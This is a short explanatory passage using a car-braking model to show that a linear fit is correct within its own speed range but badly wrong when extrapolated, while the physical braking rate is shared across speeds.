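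Suppose every car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so that a car travelling at v metres per second needs v²/16 metres to stop. For cars with speeds spread evenly between 10 and 20 metres per second, the best-fitting straight line rises by 1.9 metres for each extra metre per second. For speeds between 30 and 40, it rises by 4.4 metres. Each slope is correct for its own population, but the line for the slower cars gives a stopping distance of 61 metres at 40 metres per second, when the car needs 100. The braking rate of 8 is the same for both populations, and if a wet road halves it, every stopping distance doubles. Someone could work out this rate from the slower cars alone, but only if they already knew the formula.
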